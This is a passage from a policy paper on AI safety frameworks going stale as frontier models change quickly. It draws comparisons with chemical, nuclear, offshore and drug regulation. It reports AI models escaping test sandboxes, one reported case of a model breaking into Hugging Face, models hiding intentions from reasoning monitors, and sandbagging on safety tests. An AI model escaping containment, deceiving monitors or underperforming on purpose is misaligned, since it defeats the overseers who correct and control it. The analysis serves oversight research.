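One response to these difficulties is to apply the test to a developer's safeguards instead of the model. Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who can use a model, and monitoring for misuse. They may change little from one model to the next, and a developer can measure the effect of many changes to them in advance.

Suppose a developer's filter blocks 99 out of 100 requests for help with biological weapons in a standard test, and the developer wants to install a faster version. If the new filter also blocks 99, and does not miss any type of request that the old one caught, the developer could install it and record the evaluation. If it blocks only 90, or misses every request in a particular language, the developer would need approval.

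The reply is less convincing when the developer puts a new model behind the old filter. The filter still lets through one request in 100, but a more capable model may give a much more useful answer to that request. Under the criteria in 10 CFR 50.59, a malfunction of the filter is no more likely than before, but its consequences are worse. To find this out, the developer has to examine the model as well as the filter.

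A workable test would therefore have to set limits on the abilities of the models that a safeguard covers. The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues sets such limits. Section 50.59 has a similar provision for experiments that requires an operator to screen any use of equipment outside the bounds that the design assumed. An AI developer could test a new model, show that its dangerous abilities stayed within the limits in the safety plan, and release it without prior approval. A model that exceeded the limits would need a full review.

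With limits like these, screening could cover repairs, new filters and models that are cheaper or faster than earlier ones but no more dangerous. It would save the least time on much more capable models, which a regulator has the most reason to examine. Developers would also have to report more often than nuclear operators, who are allowed to report every 24 months. At that interval, a developer could release and withdraw several models before the regulator read the developer's reasons for deciding that none of them needed approval.

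## How fast frontier models change

Premise 2 of the argument from speed is that frontier AI models change materially within months. Developers release models often, but release dates are an unreliable guide to how much the models change. Some releases are cheaper versions of an existing model, and a developer can make a model more capable, or build a better one for its own staff, without releasing anything.

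### Release dates

The table lists OpenAI's main models from August 2025 to November 2026 and leaves out the smaller and cheaper versions.

| Model | Release |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | By 19 November 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | By 20 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | By 10 April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 |
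| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 |

The dates with "by" are when METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, added each model's results to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The models may have been released some weeks earlier. The date for GPT-5.2 comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and those for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI. The last date comes from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

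The median gap between these models is about two months. The uncertain dates make little difference, because moving a release earlier shortens one gap and lengthens the next. The average gap, 58 days, depends only on the first and last release dates.

The median gap since July 2026 falls to just over two weeks, even without counting image and voice models, if the count includes five more models that OpenAI released in autumn 2026. These are GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22 September), GPT-6.1 Sol (29 September), GPT-6.1 Terra (26 October) and GPT-6 Cyber (5 November), the last of which is listed in OpenAI's *Product News and Updates*.

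Anthropic's pace is similar. After Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, it released at least 12 more models by 9 November 2026, an average of at least one every six weeks, though some were only for selected organisations. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026 and then three more Gemini 4 models within nine days in November. These three differ in price and speed as well as ability, so the short gaps between them mostly reflect how Google divides its product range.

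Epoch AI has also measured how long models stay in first place on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The leader then changed 17 times up to June 2026, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks.

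The seven-week figure reflects competition between developers. A company can lose first place because a rival improved, even if its own models and safety plan haven't changed. The two months between OpenAI's main models are more relevant to a regulator reviewing OpenAI's plan.

### Releases that change a little and releases that change a lot

The clearest case of a material change is a release that crosses a capability threshold in the developer's framework. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, was OpenAI's first public model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded by extending its monitoring and tightening its filters. GPT-6 Astra had come out 75 days earlier, so a material change can happen within months.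 OpenAI released other models on four dates in between, but none reached that level.

Some of those releases were mainly about cost. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* explains that OpenAI trained the two models with methods similar to those behind GPT-6 Astra, to make Astra's advances available in faster and cheaper models. OpenAI then advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as having nearly Astra's intelligence at a fifth of the price. If Astra's safety plan already covers everything a cheaper model can do, most of the plan should still apply.

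A lower price can still matter for safety. Someone with a fixed budget could run five times as many copies of a model that costs a fifth as much, and more people could afford to misuse it. A reviewer would have to check whether the plan relied on a dangerous use being expensive, which is a much smaller job than assessing a new set of abilities.

Even the main models may differ little from one version to the next. GPT-5.5 scores about 8 points higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, which is roughly the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) in 2026. That gain was spread over five version numbers, so the average step was less than two points. A reviewer could reasonably have called each step minor and still missed a large overall change, as with the small modifications at the imaginary chemical site.

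A new release can also make one hazard smaller and another larger. Anthropic tests whether its models break out of a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps a model away from other systems. It deliberately weakened the sandbox and set more than 1,800 tasks, most of which a model could complete only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of tasks in which each model used files or passwords from outside:

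| Model | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

On this measure, Anthropic's newer Mythos models are much safer than the first. But suspicion of being in a test appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, except its twin Fable 5.2, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Its ability to find security flaws, which helps both people who repair software and people who attack it, also increased. In a test on 1,829 known flaws, it rediscovered 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without its safeguards.

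The same release also changed the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. In early use, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers the new protections just as robust, which would mean that most of the requests it stopped blocking were harmless. A reviewer would want to see the evidence, because a weaker filter would also block fewer requests.

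### Changes without a release

A developer can train a released model further without changing its name. Some of the almost weekly adjustments that Ball describes may be further training.

New tools can change what a model can do even if the model itself stays the same. To test a model, METR connects it to software that gives it tools and manages its work step by step. METR first tries this software on a small set of practice tasks, so that a poor set-up does not hide what the model can do. The test score reflects both the model and the software, so if a developer later gives the model better tools, the old score may be too low.

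Developers also let users choose how much computation a model spends on an answer. GPT-6.2 Astra has five such settings, from "low" to "max". Suppose a developer tested a model only at a middle setting, wrote its model report, and added a higher setting three months later. Customers could then get better answers to difficult questions, including dangerous ones, even though the model had not changed.

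Many copies of a model can also work together. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* reports Anthropic's claim that 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (write it in a form a computer can check). Tests of a single agent might not show what a thousand can do. The claim is Anthropic's own account of a task it chose, so it is weak evidence about what such groups can do in general.

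The largest changes of this kind may come from models that a company uses only internally. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October and had not released them when METR published its findings on 5 November. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that for Mythos 5. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but these estimates suggest a large change that outsiders could not have learned about from a list of released models.

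METR also estimated that Anthropic's scores on a version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

Unreleased models also affect the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress with a single jump at the first Mythos model. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

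Outsiders cannot fully check these findings. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration could help other developers speed up too.

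### Growth within one review interval

The most widely used measure of growth in AI ability is the length of task that a model can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. For GPT-5, that length was about 2 hours 17 minutes of human work, which a model usually finishes several times faster when it succeeds. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

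If this length doubles every *T* months, its growth over a review interval of *I* months is:

factor = 2^(*I*/*T*)

For example, if the length doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a 12-month interval, growing by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. In June 2026, Anthropic put the recent doubling time at roughly four months. The two figures lead to these results:

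| Review interval | Growth factor if *T* = 4 months | Growth factor if *T* = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 8 | 3.3 |
| 60 months | 32,768 | about 380 |

At either rate, task length more than triples within a year. Measurement errors would probably not overturn this. METR (2026) estimated in March that uncertainty about how long the tasks take people could make the readings for the best models about 30% too high, and it could not rule out 60%. If the year-end reading were 60% too high, meaning that the true length was only 40% of it, an eightfold increase would shrink to a factor of 3.2. At the slower rate, the same correction would leave a factor of only 1.3, but that combines the slower estimate with the largest error METR considered.

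The five-year row illustrates repeated doubling and is not a forecast. With a doubling time of four months, GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes would become about 75,000 hours, or 37 years of full-time work. With seven months, it would become about 870 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work. The three-month difference in doubling time makes the first result 86 times as large as the second.

Nobody knows whether the doubling will last five years either. METR found that steady doubling fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But growth that later levels off can look just like steady doubling in its early stages. Growth could also speed up further if AI takes over more of the research. The row does show how much change a regulator would risk missing if it reviewed a plan every five years and ignored everything in between,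 which Seveso III does not allow even for chemical sites.

The measure is already reaching its upper limit. METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It added this warning in May 2026, together with the result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Only 31 of the 228 tasks that METR (2026) counted in January take a person eight hours or more. At the faster rate, a model that starts at GPT-5's level would improve eightfold in a year and reach about 18 hours, which is past the limit.

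Researchers are building harder tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a test that Epoch developed with METR and launched in June 2026. A model works alone for up to several weeks to rebuild existing programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. By early July, the best model had scored 56%. This leaves room to measure further progress, but scores on a new test cannot simply extend the series of scores from older tests.

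### Task length and danger

A model that can complete tasks eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. They require little of the background knowledge and contact with other people that most jobs involve. METR expects the length of the tasks a model can complete to vary by several orders of magnitude between fields, so a model that can do a day's programming may manage only minutes of work in another field.

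Danger also depends on which tasks a model can do, who has access to it and what its safeguards stop. A model might learn to rebuild a large accounting program without getting better at biology. Another might gain one missing piece of knowledge about a pathogen and become much more dangerous with no change in its score on METR's tasks. A developer therefore has to test separately for each hazard in its safety plan. The growth in task length is a good reason to repeat those tests often, but developers cannot use it to predict the results.

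A model can cross an early-warning threshold while posing little immediate risk, because such thresholds are meant to be crossed before the danger arrives. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research. The models had perhaps changed enough to need a new review, even though that review found little immediate risk.

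Premise 2 is therefore true over a year and often true over a few months. The length of task that models can complete has been at least tripling each year, and OpenAI's main model moved up a level on one dangerous ability within 75 days. The evidence does not show that every release brings a new hazard. Several of OpenAI's releases in the autumn of 2026 mainly offered existing abilities at a lower price, and Anthropic's newer Mythos models escaped from their sandbox far less often than the first one. A rule requiring a full review for every release would make reviewers spend time on many such models, and it would miss any model that a developer kept for its own staff.

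## How a safety plan goes stale

Premise 3 of the argument from speed is that a safety plan gives assurance only about the system it describes. If so, the plan loses its value once the description stops being true. A plan is stale when it no longer accurately describes the system, the hazards or the safeguards. This definition excludes plans that were wrong from the start and plans that staff never followed, though people also call those out of date.

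### Stale, poor, ignored and loosened plans

The imaginary chemical site with the solvent tanks could have any of four problems with its safety report:

| Problem | At the imaginary site | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is stale | The report describes two tanks and the site has three | Update the report |
| The plan was poor from the start | Engineers miscalculated the heat from a fire when they wrote the report | Redo the calculation |
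| Staff do not follow the plan | The report promises weekly alarm tests and staff run them monthly | Go back to weekly tests |
| The operator loosened the plan on purpose | The operator rewrites the report to allow monthly tests, with no evidence that they are enough | Restore the weekly tests or supply the evidence |

An ignored safety plan is easy to mistake for a stale one, because neither describes what staff do. They differ in whether the practice or the text should change. For example, a report may promise weekly alarm tests that staff do not run. If the site still needs the tests, the plan is being ignored and staff should run them. If the operator has since bought alarms that test themselves, the promise is stale and the operator should rewrite it.

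Loosening is harder to identify, because the company can present it as an update. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Under the new version, it would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. To adjust for a rival's release, OpenAI would have to announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. The reasoning is that holding back a model does less good when people can get the same ability elsewhere. That may be true, but it depends on what competitors do rather than on new knowledge about the hazard, so this part of the revision looks more like loosening than updating.

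More frequent reviews mainly help when a plan has gone stale. They would reveal the third tank sooner. But an inspector would still have to visit the site to discover the missed alarm tests, and a reviewer who accepted a bad calculation in 2024 might well accept it again in 2025.

### Five ways of going stale

The most obvious cause is a change to the system. OpenAI's frontier AI framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives examples that don't involve a new model, such as letting customers train an existing model further or releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model on their own computer without OpenAI's filters. The model report would still describe the model's abilities correctly, but its account of what prevents misuse would be wrong.

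A plan may also omit a hazard that has become real since the plan was written. OpenAI tests its models for three kinds of dangerous ability and keeps a second list of abilities that it studies but does not yet track in the same way. The second list includes a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and resist being shut down. OpenAI may move this ability to the main list if models progress in this area. If a model gained the ability before OpenAI did so, the company could complete every test its framework requires and still miss the danger.

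Tests can also become less useful over time. OpenAI uses automated tests with a preset score that suggests a model may have reached a capability threshold. For example, a biology test might have 100 questions and a preset score of 70. At first, models that could not help anyone build a weapon might score about 30. Two years later, the answers could be all over the internet, and harmless models could score 95 along with dangerous ones. The test would then flag every model, so it would no longer help the developer decide which ones need stronger safeguards. METR's warning about task lengths above 16 hours concerns a similar limit, because its tasks cannot reliably distinguish between the best models.

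The error can also go in the opposite direction, when a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use. OpenAI calls this sandbagging when it happens in safety tests, and proposes to assume the worst plausible score if it cannot overcome the problem. Even without sandbagging, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of tests as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding ways to improve the performance of existing models.

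The assumptions behind a safeguard can fail while the safeguard stays the same. Some developers monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts, which works only if the reasoning reveals what the model is going to do. AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own research in 2025 found that a model that knows about the monitoring can learn to hide its intentions. A plan that relied on readable reasoning would then need revision, even if the developer had not changed the monitoring system.

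Finally, a plan may leave out a stage of a model's development or use. A framework that covers only public release gives no useful guidance on a model that staff already use inside the company, or on one still in training. This gap does little harm while models are weak, but it becomes serious when a model can cause damage before anyone outside the company has used it.

These five causes support premise 3 but also complicate it. A reviewed plan does lose its value as the facts it relies on change, but those facts include the tests, the users and the stage of development as well as the model. A developer that released nothing for two years could still end up with a stale plan. A new model also need not make the whole plan stale, just as a new solvent tank did not make the pages on chlorine out of date.

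### An old plan can be accurate

A plan can go stale long before its review date. The report on the imaginary site would have gone stale in 2025 if the operator had wrongly treated the third tank as minor. Another operator might break the rule by missing its deadline by two months, yet still have an accurate report because nothing relevant had changed at its site.

But the operator whose review is overdue cannot be sure of that until someone does the review. Even a review done on time helps only if the reviewers notice what has changed.

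### Twelve years at Geismar

Reviewers did not notice the problem in time at the Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana, and the plant exploded on 13 June 2013. In a 2016 report, the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, traced the cause to a change Williams had made 12 years before the explosion.

The plant made ethylene and propylene. Two heat exchangers, called reboilers, supplied heat to one of its distillation columns, and at first both ran all the time. They shared the column's relief valve, which would open if the pressure rose too high. In 2001 Williams added valves between the reboilers and the column so that staff could run one reboiler and keep the other in reserve. When staff closed the valves to the reserve reboiler, they also cut it off from the relief valve, so the pressure could not escape if its contents heated up.

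American rules require a company to review the hazards of such a change before making it. Williams did its review after the new valves were in use, and the review missed the danger. The rules also require a company to revisit its hazard analysis at least every five years. In 2006 the team doing this recognised the problem and recommended locking a valve open on each reboiler. Williams recorded the recommendation as complete, although staff had not carried it out on the reserve reboiler. The next review, in 2011, did not correct the mistake. Two years later, while trying to fix a problem in the column, staff let hot water into the reserve reboiler, which contained liquid propane. The reboiler burst, and the explosion and fire killed two workers. Another 167 people reported injuries.

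The hazard analysis went stale in 2001 because the plant had changed. The late review and the unfinished work on the valves were both non-compliant. After 2006, the company's records listed a safeguard that only one of the two reboilers had. On the day of the explosion, the last five-yearly review was about two years old, so the analysis was well within its review date.

Geismar is also relevant to premise 4, that updates between reviews cannot close the gap between the plan and the system. Williams had a duty to review the change before making it, much like the duty in Article 11 of Seveso III. The duty did not help because the company carried it out late and badly. A government that copied the duty for AI would also need a way to check that developers did the review on time and followed its recommendations.

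### What OpenAI's framework covered

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 18 December 2023, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, was in force when the events of summer 2026 tested it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement abilities, with two capability thresholds for each. At the "High" level, a model could make an existing kind of severe harm much more likely, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, a model could open up a new kind of severe harm, so OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

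An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, examines the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or someone he appoints then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. No outside regulator has to approve the framework. OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year, so the first review of the second version was due by 15 April 2026.

Some readers thought the second version was poor from the start. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, calls the High standard "super vague" and says it leaves unclear how much assurance would be enough. The wording supports this complaint, since the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk and OpenAI judges what is sufficient. Few events contradict a vague plan, so it may take longer to become visibly false, and outsiders have trouble showing that the company broke it.

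### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its AI had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). This was primarily a mistake about one model, and OpenAI could have made it even with an up-to-date framework. But the framework also paid little attention to testing as a danger in itself.

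In the framework, tests are mainly a way to find out how dangerous a model is. To get a realistic answer, OpenAI tries to test a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request, at its highest settings and with the best available tools. The tested version may therefore be more dangerous than any the public will use. For a model at the High level in cybersecurity, the framework requires security controls. It also requires safeguards against the model acting on its own, but only for "large-scale internal deployment", and it does not make clear whether a large test counts as one.

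OpenAI's framework was incomplete from the start because it lacked rules for tests. There is still a fair case for calling this staleness, because the gap became dangerous and urgent only as models improved. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. Testing such models called for less containment. But the same document warned that a model able to get past sandboxes or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk, so OpenAI could have written rules for tests at the time.

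Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) shows that, seven months before the attack, OpenAI expected its next models to reach the High level. Under a rule like the one for chemical sites, that forecast might have counted as new knowledge and prompted an early review of whether the company's test environments were still strong enough. If OpenAI did its yearly review by April 2026, it had a second chance to consider this, and the framework was not overdue for review when the agents escaped.

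The clearest sign of staleness is the failed assumption that sandboxing alone would contain a model. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

OpenAI has some evidence that monitoring would have helped in July. When it replayed the recorded activity through its new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI ran this replay itself, on an incident it already understood. A case from September is more informative because nobody knew about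 it beforehand. The monitoring worked as intended but didn't stop a model from reaching the live internet during training. The system flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later.

A defender could reasonably justify the framework's list of hazards by saying that OpenAI wrote the framework to prevent mass deaths and enormous financial losses, and that the attack on Hugging Face came nowhere near that scale. The problem with testing remains, because a company that cannot contain a model during tests may also fail to contain a more dangerous one.

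### Astra and the Critical threshold

Astra, which OpenAI released in September as GPT-6 Astra, had no part in the attack. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity ability in the model. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

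Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, as its framework required. OpenAI had written the threshold that triggered these steps before Astra existed, which counts against a strict version of premise 3. A framework can specify in advance what a company must do when tests show a certain ability, and that commitment may remain useful for models developed after it was written.

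The promise was incomplete, however, because OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards would be enough for Critical models. The framework required it to halt development until it had done so, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level. This omission did not make the plan stale, since OpenAI was open about what was missing.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Two days later it released the model with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. The framework was out of date by then, because it still contained the sentence "We do not currently possess any models that have Critical levels of capability", which had been false since 1 September.

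OpenAI also expected the update to come first, and it didn't. This is closer to non-compliance than to staleness, though "expect" is weaker than a promise. The duty to halt was firm, and OpenAI could say it met this duty by pausing work and publishing its new safeguards separately. Outside readers would struggle to check that claim because the framework contains no Critical standard to compare those safeguards with.

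### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin reports that the company had found that the document, which mostly dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that OpenAI did not present its new safety measures solely as a response to Hugging Face. Its models were also approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, and it was tightening its standards as they became more capable.

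OpenAI changed its safety practices faster than it updated its written plan. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, as of 18 August, OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. For models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model that it had rated High in cybersecurity, it now monitored all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all tests involving tools. Staff were expected to stop the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

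By November OpenAI had also introduced safety cases and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development. Its 18 November post describes these changes without announcing a new framework, and no news of a new version had appeared by 1 December 2026.

The public framework was therefore stale even where OpenAI had become more careful. The April 2025 text lists automatic monitoring of agents and limits on internet access only as possible safeguards. Nobody could use that text to hold OpenAI to the stricter practices of November, and the company could drop them without revising it. People usually worry that practice has become more dangerous than a stale plan describes, but a stale plan is also a problem when practice has improved, because improvements that exist only in blog posts are easier to reverse.

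OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union, and OpenAI describes it as complementary to the Preparedness Framework. It includes harmful manipulation, which is related to the persuasion risks that OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. A hazard missing from one document may therefore appear in the other, and a reviewer would have to read both before calling it an omission.

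### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. No court has yet tested the allegations in his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already escaped, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

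OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour since July, and had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The lawsuit makes two claims, one under California's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance. The complaint's caption does not cite SB 53, the state's law on transparency in frontier AI. The state could still rely on a breach of SB 53, because the unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices. But SB 53 is not a separate claim, so the case does not directly test whether a developer kept to a safety plan that the law required.

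The allegations also suggest a problem other than an outdated plan. If OpenAI ignored its own policies, the failure was non-compliance. If the attack was "entirely foreseeable", as the complaint also alleges, OpenAI either had a poor plan for its tests or did not follow a good one. Pachocki's account, that the company underestimated its model, is more consistent with an outdated plan. If he is right, reviewing the framework more often might have helped, but if the state is right, OpenAI needed someone with the power to inspect its test environments and stop a test that broke the rules.

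## Designs for change notification

Premise 4 of the argument from speed is that updates between scheduled reviews cannot close the gap between a safety plan and the system it describes. Whether they can depends partly on how a government designs change notification, the duty to tell the regulator about a change. A developer might send the regulator a list of its changes once a year, or it might need permission before making any change. The rules for British oil platforms, American drug factories and AI-enabled medical devices fall between these extremes.

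### Four design questions

Whoever writes a notification rule has to decide what triggers a notice, who judges whether a change is material, whether the notice comes before or after the change, and what the regulator can do in response.

Every possible trigger would miss something:

| Trigger | Example for an AI developer | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A date | A report is due every three months | A large change made the day after a report |
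| Computation | A training run exceeds a fixed size | Gains from better tools or data |
| Measured capability | A model scores higher on a test of hacking skill | Abilities that nobody tests |
| Wider access | The public gets a model that only staff used before | Changes to the model itself |
| Weaker safeguards | A new filter blocks fewer kinds of request | A more capable model behind the old filter |
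| An incident | An agent escapes from a test environment | Dangers that have not yet caused harm |
| New knowledge | Researchers find a way around a common filter | Weaknesses that nobody has studied |

Most rules therefore combine several triggers. Seveso III uses a date, major accidents, new knowledge and planned modifications.

The operator usually judges whether a change is material, although it has the most to gain from calling the change minor. A rule can limit this problem by listing changes that always count as material or by letting the regulator overrule the operator.

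A notice sent after the change does not delay the operator, but by then the regulator can only order the operator to undo the change. An AI developer can often do that quickly, for example by withdrawing a model from its website, but not if it has published the model's weights, because other people will already have copies.

When developers must give notice before making a change, the regulator may only receive the notice, may have a fixed period in which to object, or may have to approve the change. If a regulator with 30 days to object runs out of time, the change goes ahead unexamined, whereas a change that needs approval has to wait until the regulator acts. A government that expects to have too few reviewers is therefore choosing between exposing the public to unexamined changes and delaying developers.

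### Offshore platforms: approval before a material change

Britain's offshore oil and gas rules rely mainly on approval. A company must have a safety case for its platform, and the regulator must accept it. *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change*, from the trade body Offshore Energies UK, explains that a company planning a material change must first update the safety case and wait for the regulator to accept the new version. It must submit this version, with the revisions marked, at least three months before the change, unless the regulator allows a shorter period.

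The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines a material change in *Material change to a safety case* (2011) as one likely to alter the basis on which it accepted the original case. A change can be material because it deserves a fresh look at the controls, even if the company then finds that they are still adequate. HSE wrote this under 2005 regulations that it now applies only to internal waters such as estuaries, but the guidance on the current regulations uses almost the same definition.

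Suppose an operator wants to install a compressor that will increase the amount of gas on its platform. More gas could feed a larger explosion, so the change is probably material. If the operator sends HSE the revised safety case on 1 March, it normally cannot make the change before 1 June. It must wait longer if HSE has not accepted the revision by then.

HSE's examples include changes that don't alter the equipment, such as a new owner with a different management system or a major change of contractor. An AI developer could make a similar change by hiring an outside firm to monitor for misuse. The model and its filters would stay the same, but different people would have to notice alerts and act on them.

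The regulations classify a few changes in advance. Moving a production platform to a new location is always a material change to its safety case and requires approval. Drilling a well never counts as a material change because it requires a separate notice, in which the operator must describe the planned drilling at least 21 days ahead. The operator may not start if the regulator objects.

In most other cases the company judges whether a change is material, though HSE can challenge its decision or order a revision. HSE issued its 2011 definition because some companies found this difficult to judge. The OEUK guidance now gives examples, grades each one "yes", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" or "no", and lists the factors that could change the grade. An AI regulator would need a list like this even more, because nobody has decades of practice in deciding what is material for an AI model.

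Three months is too long a notice period for most changes to AI models. OpenAI's main models have appeared 58 days apart on average. A developer could send its notice before it finished training a model, but the notice could not include test results.

### Drug manufacturing: four tiers

Under American rules on drug manufacturing, the waiting time for a change depends on its risk. A company that changes how it makes an approved drug must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The rule, section 314.70 of title 21, sorts changes by their potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency (eCFR, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, where NDA means new drug application).

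| Type of change | Example | When the company may sell the changed drug |
|---|---|---|
| Major, with substantial potential for harm | A new sterilisation method that may affect sterility | After the FDA approves the change |
| Moderate | For a protein drug, equipment of a different design that leaves the process unaffected | 30 days after the FDA receives the notice, unless it objects |
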